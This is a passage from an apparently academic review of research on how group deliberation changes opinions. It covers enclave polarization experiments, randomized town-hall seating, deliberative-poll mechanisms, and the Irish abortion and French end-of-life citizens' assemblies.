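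These enclaves were also artificial. Their members were strangers who spent a few hours together, and the organizers never told them that everyone in the room was on the same side. Members of a real enclave, such as a party branch, have friendships and a shared identity to protect, which Sunstein expects to make polarization worse.

It is also hard to tell in advance who will become more extreme. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) studied individual participants in a Finnish experiment on immigration. They found that people who became more extreme did not differ from those who became more moderate in social background, thinking or emotional profile. The researchers argue against treating polarization as a sign that something has gone wrong.

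### The same company under different rules

A later Finnish experiment kept the groups like-minded and changed the discussion rules. The topic was the status of Swedish, an official language in Finland and a compulsory school subject for Finnish speakers, many of whom resent having to study it. In the recruitment survey, 73 per cent wanted Swedish lessons to be voluntary.

Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, report results for 187 Finnish speakers who took part in 2014. The researchers again scored everyone from 0 to 14, this time with 14 most favourable to Swedish, and put critics and supporters in separate groups. Everyone received the same neutral pack of facts and talked for two hours, either in person or by webcam. In half the groups, a moderator enforced rules about listening, giving reasons and letting everyone speak. In the other half, the moderator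 watched and said nothing.

| Enclave | Average before | Change with rules and active moderator | Change in free discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of Swedish | 4.15 in both | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Supporters of Swedish | 10.24 with rules, 10.18 without | −0.03 | +0.37 |

In free discussion, critics became more critical and supporters more supportive. In discussion with rules, critics became slightly less critical and supporters' views stayed the same. Across both enclaves, people's views became more extreme by an average of 0.31 points in free discussion and more moderate by 0.16 points in discussion with rules.

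Some of the clearest differences were on specific policies. Supporters who talked under the rules became more willing to make Swedish lessons voluntary, by 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale, while supporters in free discussion moved slightly the other way. The rules apparently helped people see merit in their opponents' view, even though no opponents were present.

However, the effect is small, with a gap between the two formats of 0.47 points, or about 3 per cent of the scale. Lindell and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. Their p-value for the overall difference was 0.01, and an ordinary two-tailed test would roughly double it. The tests also treat each person as an independent observation, although people in the same group influence one another, so they understate the uncertainty.

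The groups in free discussion polarized even though they had the same information pack as the others, which is some evidence against relying on a good booklet to correct a lopsided discussion. The experiment doesn't show whether the rules or the moderator made the difference, because groups got both or neither. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reaches the same conclusion, but it describes the same design, with enclaves for and against a linguistic minority, so it is probably a second analysis of the same experiment rather than a replication.

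### Random seating in nineteen town halls

Most real groups fall somewhere between a pure enclave and an even balance of views. On 26 June 2010, the organization AmericaSpeaks held town hall meetings in nineteen American cities, where nearly 3,000 people spent a day discussing how to reduce the national debt. Organizers assigned people to tables at random by handing out shuffled cards with table numbers at the door. Tables typically seated ten, so by chance some leaned conservative, some leaned liberal and others were divided.

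This lottery let Kevin Esterling, Archon Fung and Taeku Lee measure persuasion, as they explain in *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization*. Normally, if a woman's friends are conservative and she becomes more conservative, we can't tell whether they persuaded her or whether she chose them because her views were already changing. At the town halls, nobody chose their companions, and everybody had the same reading material and videos. So if moderates who drew conservative tables went home more conservative than moderates who drew liberal tables, the people they sat with must have caused the difference.

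The moderates did shift substantially toward the leaning of their table. Liberals and conservatives responded to their tables by about the same amount. Esterling and colleagues argue that the law instead predicts that conservatives should respond especially strongly as their table becomes more conservative, and liberals as theirs becomes more liberal. On a graph, the line for each should curve toward its own extreme, but the actual lines were straight or flattened slightly. The researchers found the same pattern in data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

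This test is narrower than the law calls for because it compares tables with one another instead of with their own starting points. Conservatives randomly seated at conservative tables finished to the right of similar conservatives at liberal tables, but both groups might have moved toward the centre, or both away from it. The result counts against the idea that like-minded people amplify one another's views. It is less decisive about whether conservative-leaning tables became more conservative overall, and few of the tables were true enclaves.

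People at the same table also tended to shift together on particular policies, such as cutting defence spending or introducing a federal sales tax, by more than their general politics would predict. Esterling and colleagues take this as a sign that people were responding to specific arguments and not just to liberal or conservative appeals. That may be right, but a forceful speaker could produce the same pattern. Each table also had its own moderator, who could have produced it by letting an opinion slip.

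They argue that participants weren't merely conforming, because everyone filled in the final survey privately and had no reason to please the others at their table. They also found that, among participants who called the discussion informative, liberals tended to move toward cutting programmes and conservatives toward taxing the rich. These appear to be the budget forums that Dean Baker dismissed as a propaganda exercise. If he was right about the materials, they might explain why people moved toward paying down the debt, but not the differences between tables, because every table had the same materials.

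### Students, mostly liberal and mostly undecided

Balanced briefings and outside experts can introduce opposing arguments to a group in which nobody holds them. Khan and Siu, in *How College Students Can Depolarize*, studied 541 current and former American college students who took part in an online event in May 2021. Among all the event's participants, 61 per cent were Democrats and 7 per cent were Republicans. They met in small groups run by software, which showed arguments for and against each proposal, gave speakers 45 seconds at a time and prompted anyone who had gone quiet. Participants then put questions to a panel of experts.

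Average opinion moved toward the middle of the scale on seven of the twelve proposals. The shift was statistically significant for three of them: a regional minimum wage, a national minimum wage of $15 an hour, and electing the president by national popular vote. On several other voting reforms, opinion became more extreme. Groups with no conservatives tended to keep their positions or become more moderate on economic questions, but they became more extreme on some other questions.

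Khan and Siu conclude that like-minded groups can avoid polarization under good conditions, but their evidence is suggestive at best. They report no control group, and averages that start well to the left tend to move back toward the middle in a second survey. If the average view on each proposal were equally likely to move either way, views would moderate on seven or more of the twelve proposals about 39 per cent of the time. They also report that 91 per cent of participants moderated on at least one proposal, but most people would do so across twelve proposals if they answered carelessly. The economic results are more convincing because Democrats in America in One Room also became less keen on several progressive economic proposals.

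Researchers have also tested whether groups matter at all. In a series of experiments, university students spent a semester learning about nanotechnology, a subject most knew little about. In three of the studies, some students discussed its ethical problems in groups while others considered the same problems alone. Most students became slightly more cautious about the technology, and the two sets ended up with much the same attitudes. Prompts to think critically also had little effect. They made a significant difference to how extreme students' attitudes became in six of 72 comparisons, when about four would be expected by chance.

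In another nanotechnology study, researchers compared like-minded groups with mixed ones and found that the effect of group type depended on personality. Students who scored high on openness to experience were the least likely to become more extreme in mixed groups and the most likely to do so in like-minded groups. This would make sense if open-minded people are more influenced by whatever they hear. But it is one result from a project that tested many combinations, so it needs to be replicated.

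### Asking the group for a decision

The Colorado groups tried to agree, whereas the Finnish groups finished with individual surveys. This difference might explain as much of the contrast as the Finnish rules do, but neither experiment varied the task. Most of what researchers know about groups that have to decide comes from juries. Observers of real and simulated juries have found that most jurors begin deliberating with a verdict in mind and want to settle on one quickly.

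Discussion can move a jury in a different direction depending on whether jurors answer in dollars or on a rating scale. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports the punitive damages experiments, in which discussion tended to raise awards across more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. The same researchers found that when jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be on a fixed scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as the law of group polarization predicts. Asking a forum how much to spend on prisons could therefore produce a different kind of shift from asking it how important prisons are.

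Requiring a unanimous verdict could make jurors listen to a lone dissenter, but it also gives them a reason to pressure her to give in. Under majority rule, they can ignore her. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) used a rare set of real jury deliberations to question the trend toward letting civil juries decide without unanimity. They focus on verdicts, though, and didn't set out to test whether unanimity makes jurors' private opinions more extreme or more alike.

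The political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg varied both the decision rule and the number of women in small groups that discussed how to redistribute income. Under majority rule, outnumbered women spoke much less than their share, and requiring unanimity narrowed the gap. A group's composition and task can therefore interact, so a rule that helps women in one group may do little for them in another. Unequal speaking time can lead to domination, because the group hears fewer of the arguments women would have made, but it doesn't show that domination occurred.

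The evidence on public and private answers is even less direct, because none of these experiments put people through the same discussion and then randomly assigned some to answer publicly and others privately. Answering in private should reduce social comparison, but Stoner's students kept some of their groups' shift toward risk when they answered alone afterwards. Once a group has reached a public decision, a confidential questionnaire may come too late to undo the decision's influence.

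### How much weight each condition can bear

Free discussion among people who already agree is the best-supported cause of more extreme views. The Colorado experiment and the Finnish language experiment both found this effect, on different subjects and in different countries, and the review of 80 studies supports it. Rules and an active moderator seem to prevent the effect, but the evidence for this is mainly one randomized comparison with a small effect. The results from the opponents' enclaves in the immigration experiment are also consistent with it.

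Mixing people with different views has a larger but less consistent measured effect. In Finland, it changed the views of immigration opponents a lot, while supporters' views stayed the same. Organizers who mix a group can expect views to change, but can't assume that both sides will move toward each other.

We largely have to infer how asking a group for a joint decision affects its members' views. There are good reasons to expect it to make their views more alike, and views in the Colorado groups did become more alike. But those groups were also like-minded, and their members answered the same questions twice, which can narrow the spread of opinions even without discussion. The Finnish researchers focused on averages, so their results don't show whether members of enclaves that didn't become more extreme still became more alike. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to ask some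 enclaves and some mixed groups to reach a decision, have the rest only talk, and measure the spread of private opinions in each group.

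## Studies of mechanism: what changes, and what changes it

Between the two surveys of a deliberative poll, participants read a booklet, talk to their families, argue with strangers and listen to experts. The experiments on group design varied the groups' members and rules, but most participants got both information and discussion. If reading the booklet at home would have changed people's views just as much, these polls are mainly evidence about the effects of information. It is also unclear what changes in a person when her policy attitude does. She may have new beliefs or new values, or she may have worked out which policy fits the beliefs and values she already had.

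### Reading, thinking and talking

In one of the 21 pooled polls, the organizers separated the formal discussion from everything around it. In March 2002, residents of the New Haven area spent a weekend discussing the future of the local airport and whether neighbouring towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, explains that half of the sixteen groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first and the other half started with tax sharing. The 132 participants answered the same questions before the event, after Saturday's first session and at the end of the weekend. By the middle survey, everyone had received a booklet on both issues and could have talked about them at home, but each person had formally discussed only one.

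The formal session made a large difference to attitudes on tax sharing. Farrar and colleagues scored these attitudes from −1 to 1, with higher scores for people who preferred voluntary sharing or state incentives to leaving each town in control of its own revenue. Among participants who had discussed tax sharing, the average rose from −0.15 to 0.16 by the middle survey. Among those who had discussed only the airport, it barely moved, from −0.07 to −0.09, so the booklet and the conversations at home had apparently not shifted the average by themselves. This group's average rose to 0.23 after they too had discussed tax sharing.

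The airport results are less clear. By the middle survey, support for expanding flights rather than ending them had fallen by 0.17 among people who had discussed the airport and by 0.09 among people who hadn't. Because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change happened before the weekend. But the fall among people who hadn't discussed the airport was not significant either, and at face value the figures suggest that the morning session produced about half of the change among those who had. Farrar and colleagues suspect that discussion has less effect on familiar issues. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on expanding the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

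Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, put more weight on private thought. They studied a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. They call this private reflection "deliberation within". However, the information came first, so jurors who were easy to persuade had probably changed their views before the discussion started. The study also had no control group.

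Landemore and Mercier address this challenge in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, using the argumentative theory of reasoning. On this theory, people reason mainly to persuade others. When they think alone they mostly collect support for what they already believe, and they need opponents to point out the flaws.

In a 2017 experiment, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues compared the two directly (*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*). They recruited constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. Some discussed it by text chat in small moderated groups. Others worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that made it hard to skip ahead. A control group had access to the same material but could ignore it. In total, 402 people completed the final survey.

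People who discussed the issue scored 9 percentage points higher than the control group on questions about whether they had learned something or changed their minds, and people who thought about it alone scored 5 points higher. On a knowledge quiz, the gains were 4 points after discussion and 7 after private thought, a difference that could easily be chance. Discussion therefore gave people a stronger sense of having reconsidered, but no clear advantage in knowledge. Minozzi and colleagues did not report whether participants' views on immigration had moved any further, and a lively conversation might make people feel they have changed their minds more than they have. The people who kept an appointment to chat may also have been keener than those who filled in a questionnaire whenever they liked, though the researchers weighted the data to reduce such differences.

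Private study may account for most of the change on some subjects, as the nanotechnology experiments also suggested. The tax-sharing result is the best evidence that a formal session can add a lot, but each New Haven session combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, so the effect may not have come from talking with strangers.

### Calculating what informed citizens would think

If information causes most of the opinion change in deliberation, researchers might be able to estimate informed opinion from ordinary surveys, without holding a meeting. The political scientist Larry Bartels (1996) did this for votes, and Scott Althaus (1998) did it for policy opinions. The method compares people who are alike except in how much they know about politics. Suppose 45 per cent of poorly informed renters support a new property tax, against 60 per cent of well-informed renters of the same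 age, income and party. The model gives each poorly informed renter a 60 per cent chance of supporting it. Researchers do the same for every other kind of person, then add up the results to estimate what a fully informed public would think.

This estimate could differ from the result of a deliberative poll for several reasons. The well-informed renters may have learned about politics because they already cared about taxes, in which case giving other renters the same facts wouldn't give them the same views. The well-informed renters also got their knowledge from ordinary news and from friends who mostly agree with them, not from a balanced briefing. And the renter in the model never meets a homeowner who is struggling to pay the tax, so she learns which policy suits people like her but gets no reason to care more about anyone else.

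The method also assumes that knowledge changes opinions, and the evidence from deliberative polls is mixed. Farrar and colleagues cite earlier polls in which the participants who finished knowing most had changed their views most. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, studied an online poll on Iraq, trade and other issues in the 2004 American election and found that participants who learned more did not change their views more. Westwood suggests that participants in earlier polls began with almost no knowledge of the obscure subjects discussed, whereas people already had firm opinions about Iraq. A quiz is also a crude measure of knowledge, because it may not cover the fact that changes someone's mind.

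### What people said to one another

Westwood also examined transcripts from 15 of the poll's groups, with 264 members. Coders rated how well speakers justified 2,332 statements and noted whether each was addressed to the whole group or to a particular person. About 75 per cent of the statements aimed at one person had a reasonably good justification, compared with 41 per cent of those aimed at the group. For each justified argument people received from someone more liberal than themselves, they tended to become more liberal by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative members had smaller effects in the other direction, on three of the four issues tested.

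Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern, even without good arguments persuading people. A participant who starts at the conservative end of her group will receive most of her arguments from people more liberal than she is, but she would also tend to drift left in a second survey even if nobody had spoken to her. Westwood's models adjust for party and for how far people started from their group's median, but not for which side of it they started on.

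Goyal and colleagues analysed a larger set of transcripts, from a 2021 online event for American students that was apparently the one Khan and Siu studied. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 models to score 6,232 statements from 116 groups for justification, novelty and support for the proposal under discussion, with support scored from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). A group whose statements averaged 1.5 for support ended up about 0.8 points more favourable to the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 10, than an otherwise similar group whose statements averaged 1.

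Participants who said nothing about a proposal also moved in the direction of what they heard, by about three quarters as much. This makes it harder to argue that speakers were only announcing opinions they had already formed from the booklet, since the silent members of supportive groups had read the same one. But the event had no control group, and members of a discussion group may have had other things in common, such as a popular member others wanted to agree with. Neblo, in *Change for the Better?*, studied groups of people who already knew one another and, according to Goyal and colleagues, found that influence depended on respect, not on friendship or familiarity.

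The link between what people heard and how their views changed was stronger in groups that justified their statements more. How novel the statements were made no significant difference to that link. Goyal and colleagues suggest that organizers should encourage people to justify their points and worry less about introducing new information.

That advice needs two qualifications. "Justification" here meant giving examples or anecdotes, so a personal story could score higher than a careful general argument. The finding may be partly about storytelling, which would fit a smaller study they cite, where sharing personal experiences had a significant effect on opinions. The estimate for novelty is also very uncertain. Its margin of error extends almost as high as the estimate for justification, so the study can't establish that justification matters more than novelty.

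### Changes that averages and spreads miss

A group can end with the same average opinion and spread whether its members kept their order on the opinion scale or overtook one another. Goyal and colleagues call this overtaking "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of people who kept their order minus the number who swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. Lower values mean more mixing.

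They compared participants with controls in two large online polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll covered 32 countries and dealt with bullying and harassment in virtual reality, and the 2023 poll dealt with generative AI. In the 2022 poll, the typical question had a τ of 0.25 among participants and 0.30 among controls, and τ was lower for participants on 69 of the 71 questions. In the 2023 poll, the typical values were 0.33 and 0.39, and τ was lower for participants on 41 of the 44 questions.

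The result is very consistent, but the effect is small. A τ of 0.30 means that about 35 in every 100 pairs of people swapped order without any deliberation, presumably because many of them had no firm opinion. Among participants, about 38 in every 100 pairs did, so deliberation reordered an extra two or three.

In the 2022 poll, the spread of opinions grew on 28 of the 71 questions among participants but on only two among controls, a difference that an average across questions would hide. Deliberation therefore seems to have sharpened disagreement on some subjects, while answering the survey twice without deliberating almost always reduced it.

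Goyal and colleagues interpret mixing as a sign of genuine reconsideration. It may be, but some participants may have answered more carelessly than the controls because they were tired by the end of the event. Reconsideration also doesn't always produce mixing. If a good argument moves everyone up by one point, everyone has changed their mind but τ is still 1.

### Five explanations that failed at Europolis

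Most studies test one favoured mechanism. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) tested five against one another, using a deliberative poll called Europolis. In May 2009, 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. Sanders compared them with 729 people who stayed at home. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' support for immigration rose from 5.47 in April to 5.79 in August, while the control group's support barely changed. Participants also became more favourable to the European Union itself, which was not one of the topics.

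Sanders first considered whether people who accept such an invitation are unusually open to changing their minds. Weighting participants to resemble the control group in education, gender and political interest made little difference. He then tested whether opinions had changed more among people who learned more, whose groups rated their discussion highly, whose initial views differed from their group's, or who said that the experts, politicians, documents or other participants had clarified their thinking. By his count, four of 72 estimated effects were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Sanders concluded that none of the five explanations was satisfactory.

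The failure may be partly due to the measurements. He had to use participants' own ratings of discussion quality because the project could afford to code transcripts from only seven of the 25 groups, too few for his analysis. Goyal and colleagues cite a later transcript study of thirteen groups, which found that statements backed by reasons did produce more change. Different people may also have moved for different reasons, in which case no single explanation would show up strongly in the averages.

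Participants' willingness to fight climate change even at the expense of the economy rose from 5.87 in April to 6.29 by the time they arrived in Brussels, and to 6.65 by the end. More than half of the rise happened before the formal discussions. However, Sanders did not survey the control group at those points, and its score also rose somewhat by August, so news events may explain part of the early rise.

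### Whether preferences fit the reasons for them

The other question is what deliberation changes. Goodin and Niemeyer studied a Queensland jury that considered the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) use this case in *How Deliberation Happens* to explain their Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well a group's policy preferences fit the values and beliefs its members express.

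The twelve jurors each sorted a set of statements by how much they agreed or disagreed with them. Some statements were mainly about facts, such as whether erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs, and others were closer to values, such as whether World Heritage areas should have any development. The jurors also ranked five options for the road, which ranged from closing it to covering it with bitumen.

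The researchers then compared every pair of jurors. Suppose two jurors' answers to the statements have a correlation of 0.7, but their rankings of the options have a correlation of only 0.1. They see the issue in much the same way but want different things done about it, which suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected the policy to the reasons. The fit between their answers and their rankings would improve if the correlation between their rankings rose to 0.6, or if they came to disagree about the statements as much as they did about the options. People who disagree about what to do can therefore still score high, as long as they disagree about the reasons to a similar degree.

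The Queensland jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that misleading campaigns by environmental and development interests had divided people who agreed about much of the issue. Once the jurors had looked at the whole issue, their preferences came to reflect that agreement. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues examined. In a Swedish study, it improved substantially in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group, so taking the survey twice doesn't explain the gain. The 2025 comparison of 22 minipublics measured reasoning the same way.

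The index can still score a reasonable difference as poor reasoning. Two jurors might agree with all the same statements but prefer different options because one lives at the end of the road and needs it to reach a hospital. If none of the statements covers this, her preference will look poorly connected to her reasons. Niemeyer and colleagues also accept that conformity would raise the score if it made people agree about both the statements and the options. Such conformity is less likely because the surveys were confidential and many groups continued to disagree.

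### Agreeing about the question

Farrar and colleagues looked for a different kind of order in people's preferences. Suppose three people have to decide whether New Haven's airport should end, maintain or expand its passenger flights.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | End | Maintain | Expand |
| Ben | Maintain | Expand | End |
| Carol | Expand | End | Maintain |

Ann and Carol prefer ending the flights to maintaining them. Ann and Ben prefer maintaining them to expanding them, and Ben and Carol prefer expanding them to ending them. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the result depends on which two options they vote on last.

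Ann and Ben seem to think the choice is about how many flights there should be. Carol doesn't, since she wants more flights but would rather have none than keep the present number. She may think a half-used airport wastes money. Suppose discussion persuades her to treat the number of flights as the main issue, and she now ranks "maintain" second. "Maintain" then beats both alternatives by two votes to one, even though nobody's first choice has changed. Their preferences have become single-peaked, meaning the options can be arranged along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite.

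Perfect single-peakedness almost never occurs in a large group, so Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line. On tax sharing, this share rose from 0.52 to 0.80 over the whole event. By the middle survey, it had risen from 0.47 to 0.78 among people who had discussed the issue, but only from 0.56 to 0.63 among those who hadn't. On the airport, it rose only from 0.77 to 0.81 over the whole event. The shares for the two issues are not directly comparable, because the minimum possible share is 0.67 for the airport, which had three options, and 0.33 for tax sharing, which had four.

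People can agree about what a choice involves but disagree about the answer. Farrar and colleagues cite evidence from earlier deliberative polls that agreement on a particular ranking tends to fall as single-peakedness rises. They also accept that participants may simply learn the ordering that politicians and experts already use. Carol would then have adopted the conventional way of seeing the issue, which isn't necessarily better than her own.

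### Do the values themselves move?

Deliberation probably doesn't change people's values much, although researchers have seldom measured values directly enough to be sure. Beliefs clearly change. In New Haven, the share of correct answers on a factual quiz rose from 37 to 59 per cent, and in the statements that Gastil and colleagues studied, beliefs about facts shifted more systematically than opinions or policy recommendations. The fit between preferences and reasons also improves in most of the forums where researchers have measured it. But the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures this fit, pools values with beliefs, so a higher score could mean that a juror came to care more about the rainforest or that the juror learned the road was harming it. Nobody can yet say how much of the measured change is in values and how much is in beliefs.

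Neblo suggests an indirect test of how deliberation changes opinions. Ideology should predict people's opinions better afterwards if deliberation helps them work out which policies match their ideology, and less well if they stop asking what they want for themselves and start asking what the group should do. Farrar and colleagues suggest a similar test that uses social background as a rough guide to people's interests. Background should predict participants' attitudes better if they learn which policies benefit them, and less well if they give more weight to the public interest.

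The climate question at Europolis comes closest to measuring values, because people had to choose between protecting the climate and economic growth. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, taking part raised support for protecting the climate by about 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Participants may have come to care more about the climate, or they may have learned that climate change was worse than they thought or that cutting emissions would cost less, which could change their answers without changing their values.

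## Citizens' assemblies on moral questions

Most deliberative polls concern policies that people with the same values can disagree about. Abortion and assisted dying look like better tests of whether discussion changes moral views, and some governments have put these questions to citizens' assemblies. The Irish assembly on abortion (2016–17) and the French convention on the end of life (2022–23) each spent months on one subject, and the law in both countries later changed in the direction they recommended. But there is little evidence of what members thought beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much deliberation affected their recommendations.

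### Ireland's assembly on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which in effect banned abortion. Only another referendum could remove the amendment. In 2016 a new minority government needed the support of an independent member of parliament who had made the issue a condition of joining the coalition, so abortion went to the top of the assembly's agenda. In *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020) describe how the assembly worked and report their surveys of its members.

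A market research company recruited 99 citizens by knocking on doors, with targets for sex, age, social class and region. Recruiters told people what the assembly would discuss and turned away anyone who had campaigned, or planned to campaign, for a group with an interest in any of the topics. The government appointed a judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. Some members dropped out, and the organizers recruited 24 more over the course of the meetings.

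The assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Members received briefing papers in advance and listened to experts. Most of the expert talks were meant to be neutral, but the organizers sometimes paired experts who disagreed. Members also heard from campaign groups and from women affected by the abortion laws. After each set of presentations, they asked questions and talked at small tables with trained moderators.

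Members voted by secret ballot in several steps on the last weekend. Under the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1*, a majority for keeping the amendment in full would have ended the process. Instead, members went on to decide what should replace it, and voted 51 to 38 for a provision that explicitly let parliament legislate on abortion, according to The Irish Post. That ballot was about what the constitution should contain, so the 38 did not necessarily oppose abortion.

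The next day, the Citizens' Assembly voted on the moral question. *Ballot 4B* listed 13 reasons for an abortion, from a serious physical risk to the woman's life to no restriction as to reasons. For each one, members could choose "never", up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks, no time limit, or "prefer not to state an opinion". On abortion with no restriction as to reasons, 52 members were in favour at some stage of pregnancy, 29 chose "never" and six gave no opinion (Irish Examiner's *Everything you need to know about the Citizens' Assembly recommendations on abortion*). One newspaper headline put support at 64 per cent, which excludes those six. Including them, 60 per cent were in favour and a third were opposed.

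### Where the Irish members started

The organizers did not let Farrell and colleagues ask members about abortion until the third weekend, so the surveys cover only the second half of the process. The ballots therefore show members' final views but not how much those views had changed. The table compares members with a national telephone poll of 1,029 adults from February and March 2017.

| | For change | Against | Undecided or no answer | For, among those who took a side |
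|---|---|---|---|---|
| National poll | 38% | 23% | 39% | 62% |
| Members, start of third weekend | 62% | 9% | 29% | 87% |
| Members, end of fifth weekend | 86% | 6% | 8% | 94% |

Of all members, 62 per cent wanted change, compared with 38 per cent of all those polled, so the fact that the number 62 appears twice does not mean the assembly matched the public. The questions also differed. The poll asked about repealing the amendment and removing the right to life of the unborn, whereas members said whether the current constitutional position should stay as it was. Someone who wanted a slightly looser ban would have counted as a supporter of change in the assembly but might have opposed repeal in the poll.

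To get closer to members' starting views, Farrell and colleagues used a vaguer question that they could ask from the first morning: whether the constitution in its current form should be changed. About 53 per cent of members agreed, compared with 52 per cent in the national poll. But only 5 per cent of members disagreed, compared with 22 per cent of the public, and far more members were undecided. If this question is a fair guide to views on abortion, the assembly began with about the same share of reformers as the public, but too few opponents and many more undecided people.

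It is only a rough guide, because people can want to change a constitution for many reasons. The correlation between members' answers to the two questions was 0.54 in absolute value, so answers to one account for less than a third of the variation in answers to the other.

Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives chose not to take part. Media coverage of the campaign for repeal was growing while recruiters were knocking on doors, and people who feel that public opinion is against them may not want to spend five weekends defending their view. The ban on campaigners may also have put some conservatives off. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can check it because there are no data on the people who refused.

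Members' views shifted over the period the researchers could measure, from the third weekend to the end. The average rose from about 3.85 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is more than the typical shift of a discussion group in the pooled deliberative polls. Among the 74 members who answered both times, the change was statistically significant. Most of it came from the undecided, whose number fell from 25 to 4. The assembly had no control group, but national polls were fairly stable in the run-up to the referendum, so a general shift in public opinion is unlikely to explain the change.

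The assembly polarized by Sunstein's definition, since it started out leaning toward reform and ended up leaning further. Members may have gone along with the majority, or they may have found the arguments for reform more convincing. Farrell and colleagues say they don't have the data to tell which.

In their table on the general constitutional question, agreement that the constitution should change rose between Saturday morning and Sunday afternoon in each of the first four weekends. After three of those weekends, it had fallen back somewhat by the next meeting. For example, it rose from 56 to 64 per cent during the second weekend and was at 57 per cent when the third began. Members' views may not have fully settled, though some of this is noise, because one member accounts for more than a percentage point and attendance varied. The pattern resembles the reversion after America in One Room,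 on a scale of weeks, but the Irish members kept coming back, and by the end agreement had reached 72 per cent.

### What the referendum can and can't confirm

In 2018 Irish voters repealed the Eighth Amendment by 66 to 34 per cent. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the assembly's views coincided with the public's. The two groups did agree about the direction, which happened in fewer than half of the cases that Webb compared.

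However, the referendum doesn't show that deliberation revealed what the public would think on reflection. Thirteen polls before the vote averaged 65 per cent for change and 35 per cent against, close to the final result, so a simple poll would have predicted it at least as well as the assembly did. Assembly members were also considerably keener on constitutional change than voters were on repeal.

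The assembly may have had more effect on what politicians were willing to propose. Its recommendations were much more liberal than commentators had expected, and a parliamentary committee followed its lead on the details of the law. People who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote for repeal, but that may be partly because supporters of repeal had more reason to take an interest in it.

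### France's convention on the end of life

The French convention was larger and much longer. In September 2022 the national ethics committee concluded that the state could ethically allow assisted dying, provided it also improved palliative care. President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention the same day. The prime minister asked the convention whether the existing end-of-life framework suited the situations people faced or needed changes.

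The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, organized the assembly. It recruited 184 members by calling randomly generated telephone numbers and balancing the group by sex, age, region, type of area, education and occupation. It did not use views on assisted dying as a criterion. Members met for 27 days in nine sessions between December 2022 and April 2023, and nobody dropped out.

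They questioned nearly 70 people, including Catholic, Muslim, Jewish, Protestant and Orthodox leaders, philosophers, nurses, palliative care doctors and patients' representatives. In January, the head of a group that campaigns for assisted dying debated the head of the French palliative care society, which opposes it. Witnesses also came from six countries or regions abroad, most of which already allowed some form of assisted dying. The foreign witnesses at the opening session were a Belgian and two representatives of Dignitas, a Swiss organization that helps people to die, so members heard about practice abroad well before the January debate.

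Members voted on assisted dying in February, at the sixth session, after hearing most of the witnesses. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a medical newspaper, reported that 72 per cent favoured assisted suicide, in which patients take the lethal drug themselves, and 66 per cent favoured euthanasia, in which somebody else gives it to them. In March, 75.6 per cent of members who voted favoured allowing some form of assisted dying and 23 per cent were against. Researchers gave members questionnaires during the convention, but there is no earlier measurement to compare the votes with, so the votes, like the Irish ballots, do not show how far members' views had moved.

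Polls of the wider public can't fill the gap. A survey in October 2022 found that 78 per cent of French adults wanted the convention to recommend legalization (Le Quotidien du Médecin). That is almost the same as the convention's final figure, so perhaps 27 days of work left the overall balance of opinion unchanged. But the group campaigning for legalization sponsored the survey, and poll results depended heavily on the question asked. Le Quotidien du Médecin described the respondents to another poll from before the convention as divided over changing the law.

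The convention's majority was also less united than the headline suggests, because members disagreed about the form assisted dying should take. Forty per cent wanted patients to be able to choose between assisted suicide and euthanasia. Another 28 per cent wanted assisted suicide to be the rule and euthanasia an exception, 10 per cent wanted assisted suicide alone, and 3 per cent wanted euthanasia alone. The members' report describes a majority for allowing both, which is correct only if the first two groups are added together.

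France did not hold a referendum. Parliament did not pass a law until July 2026, after the Senate had rejected the bill three times. The National Assembly's final vote was 291 to 241, with 29 abstentions, a much narrower margin than in the convention (Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi sur le droit* (2026)). The law covers adults with an advanced, serious and incurable illness whose suffering is unbearable or resists treatment. Like the convention's proposals, it includes a conscience clause for health workers. The Constitutional Council upheld it in August with three reservations about how to interpret it (AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026)).

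### A minority that grew

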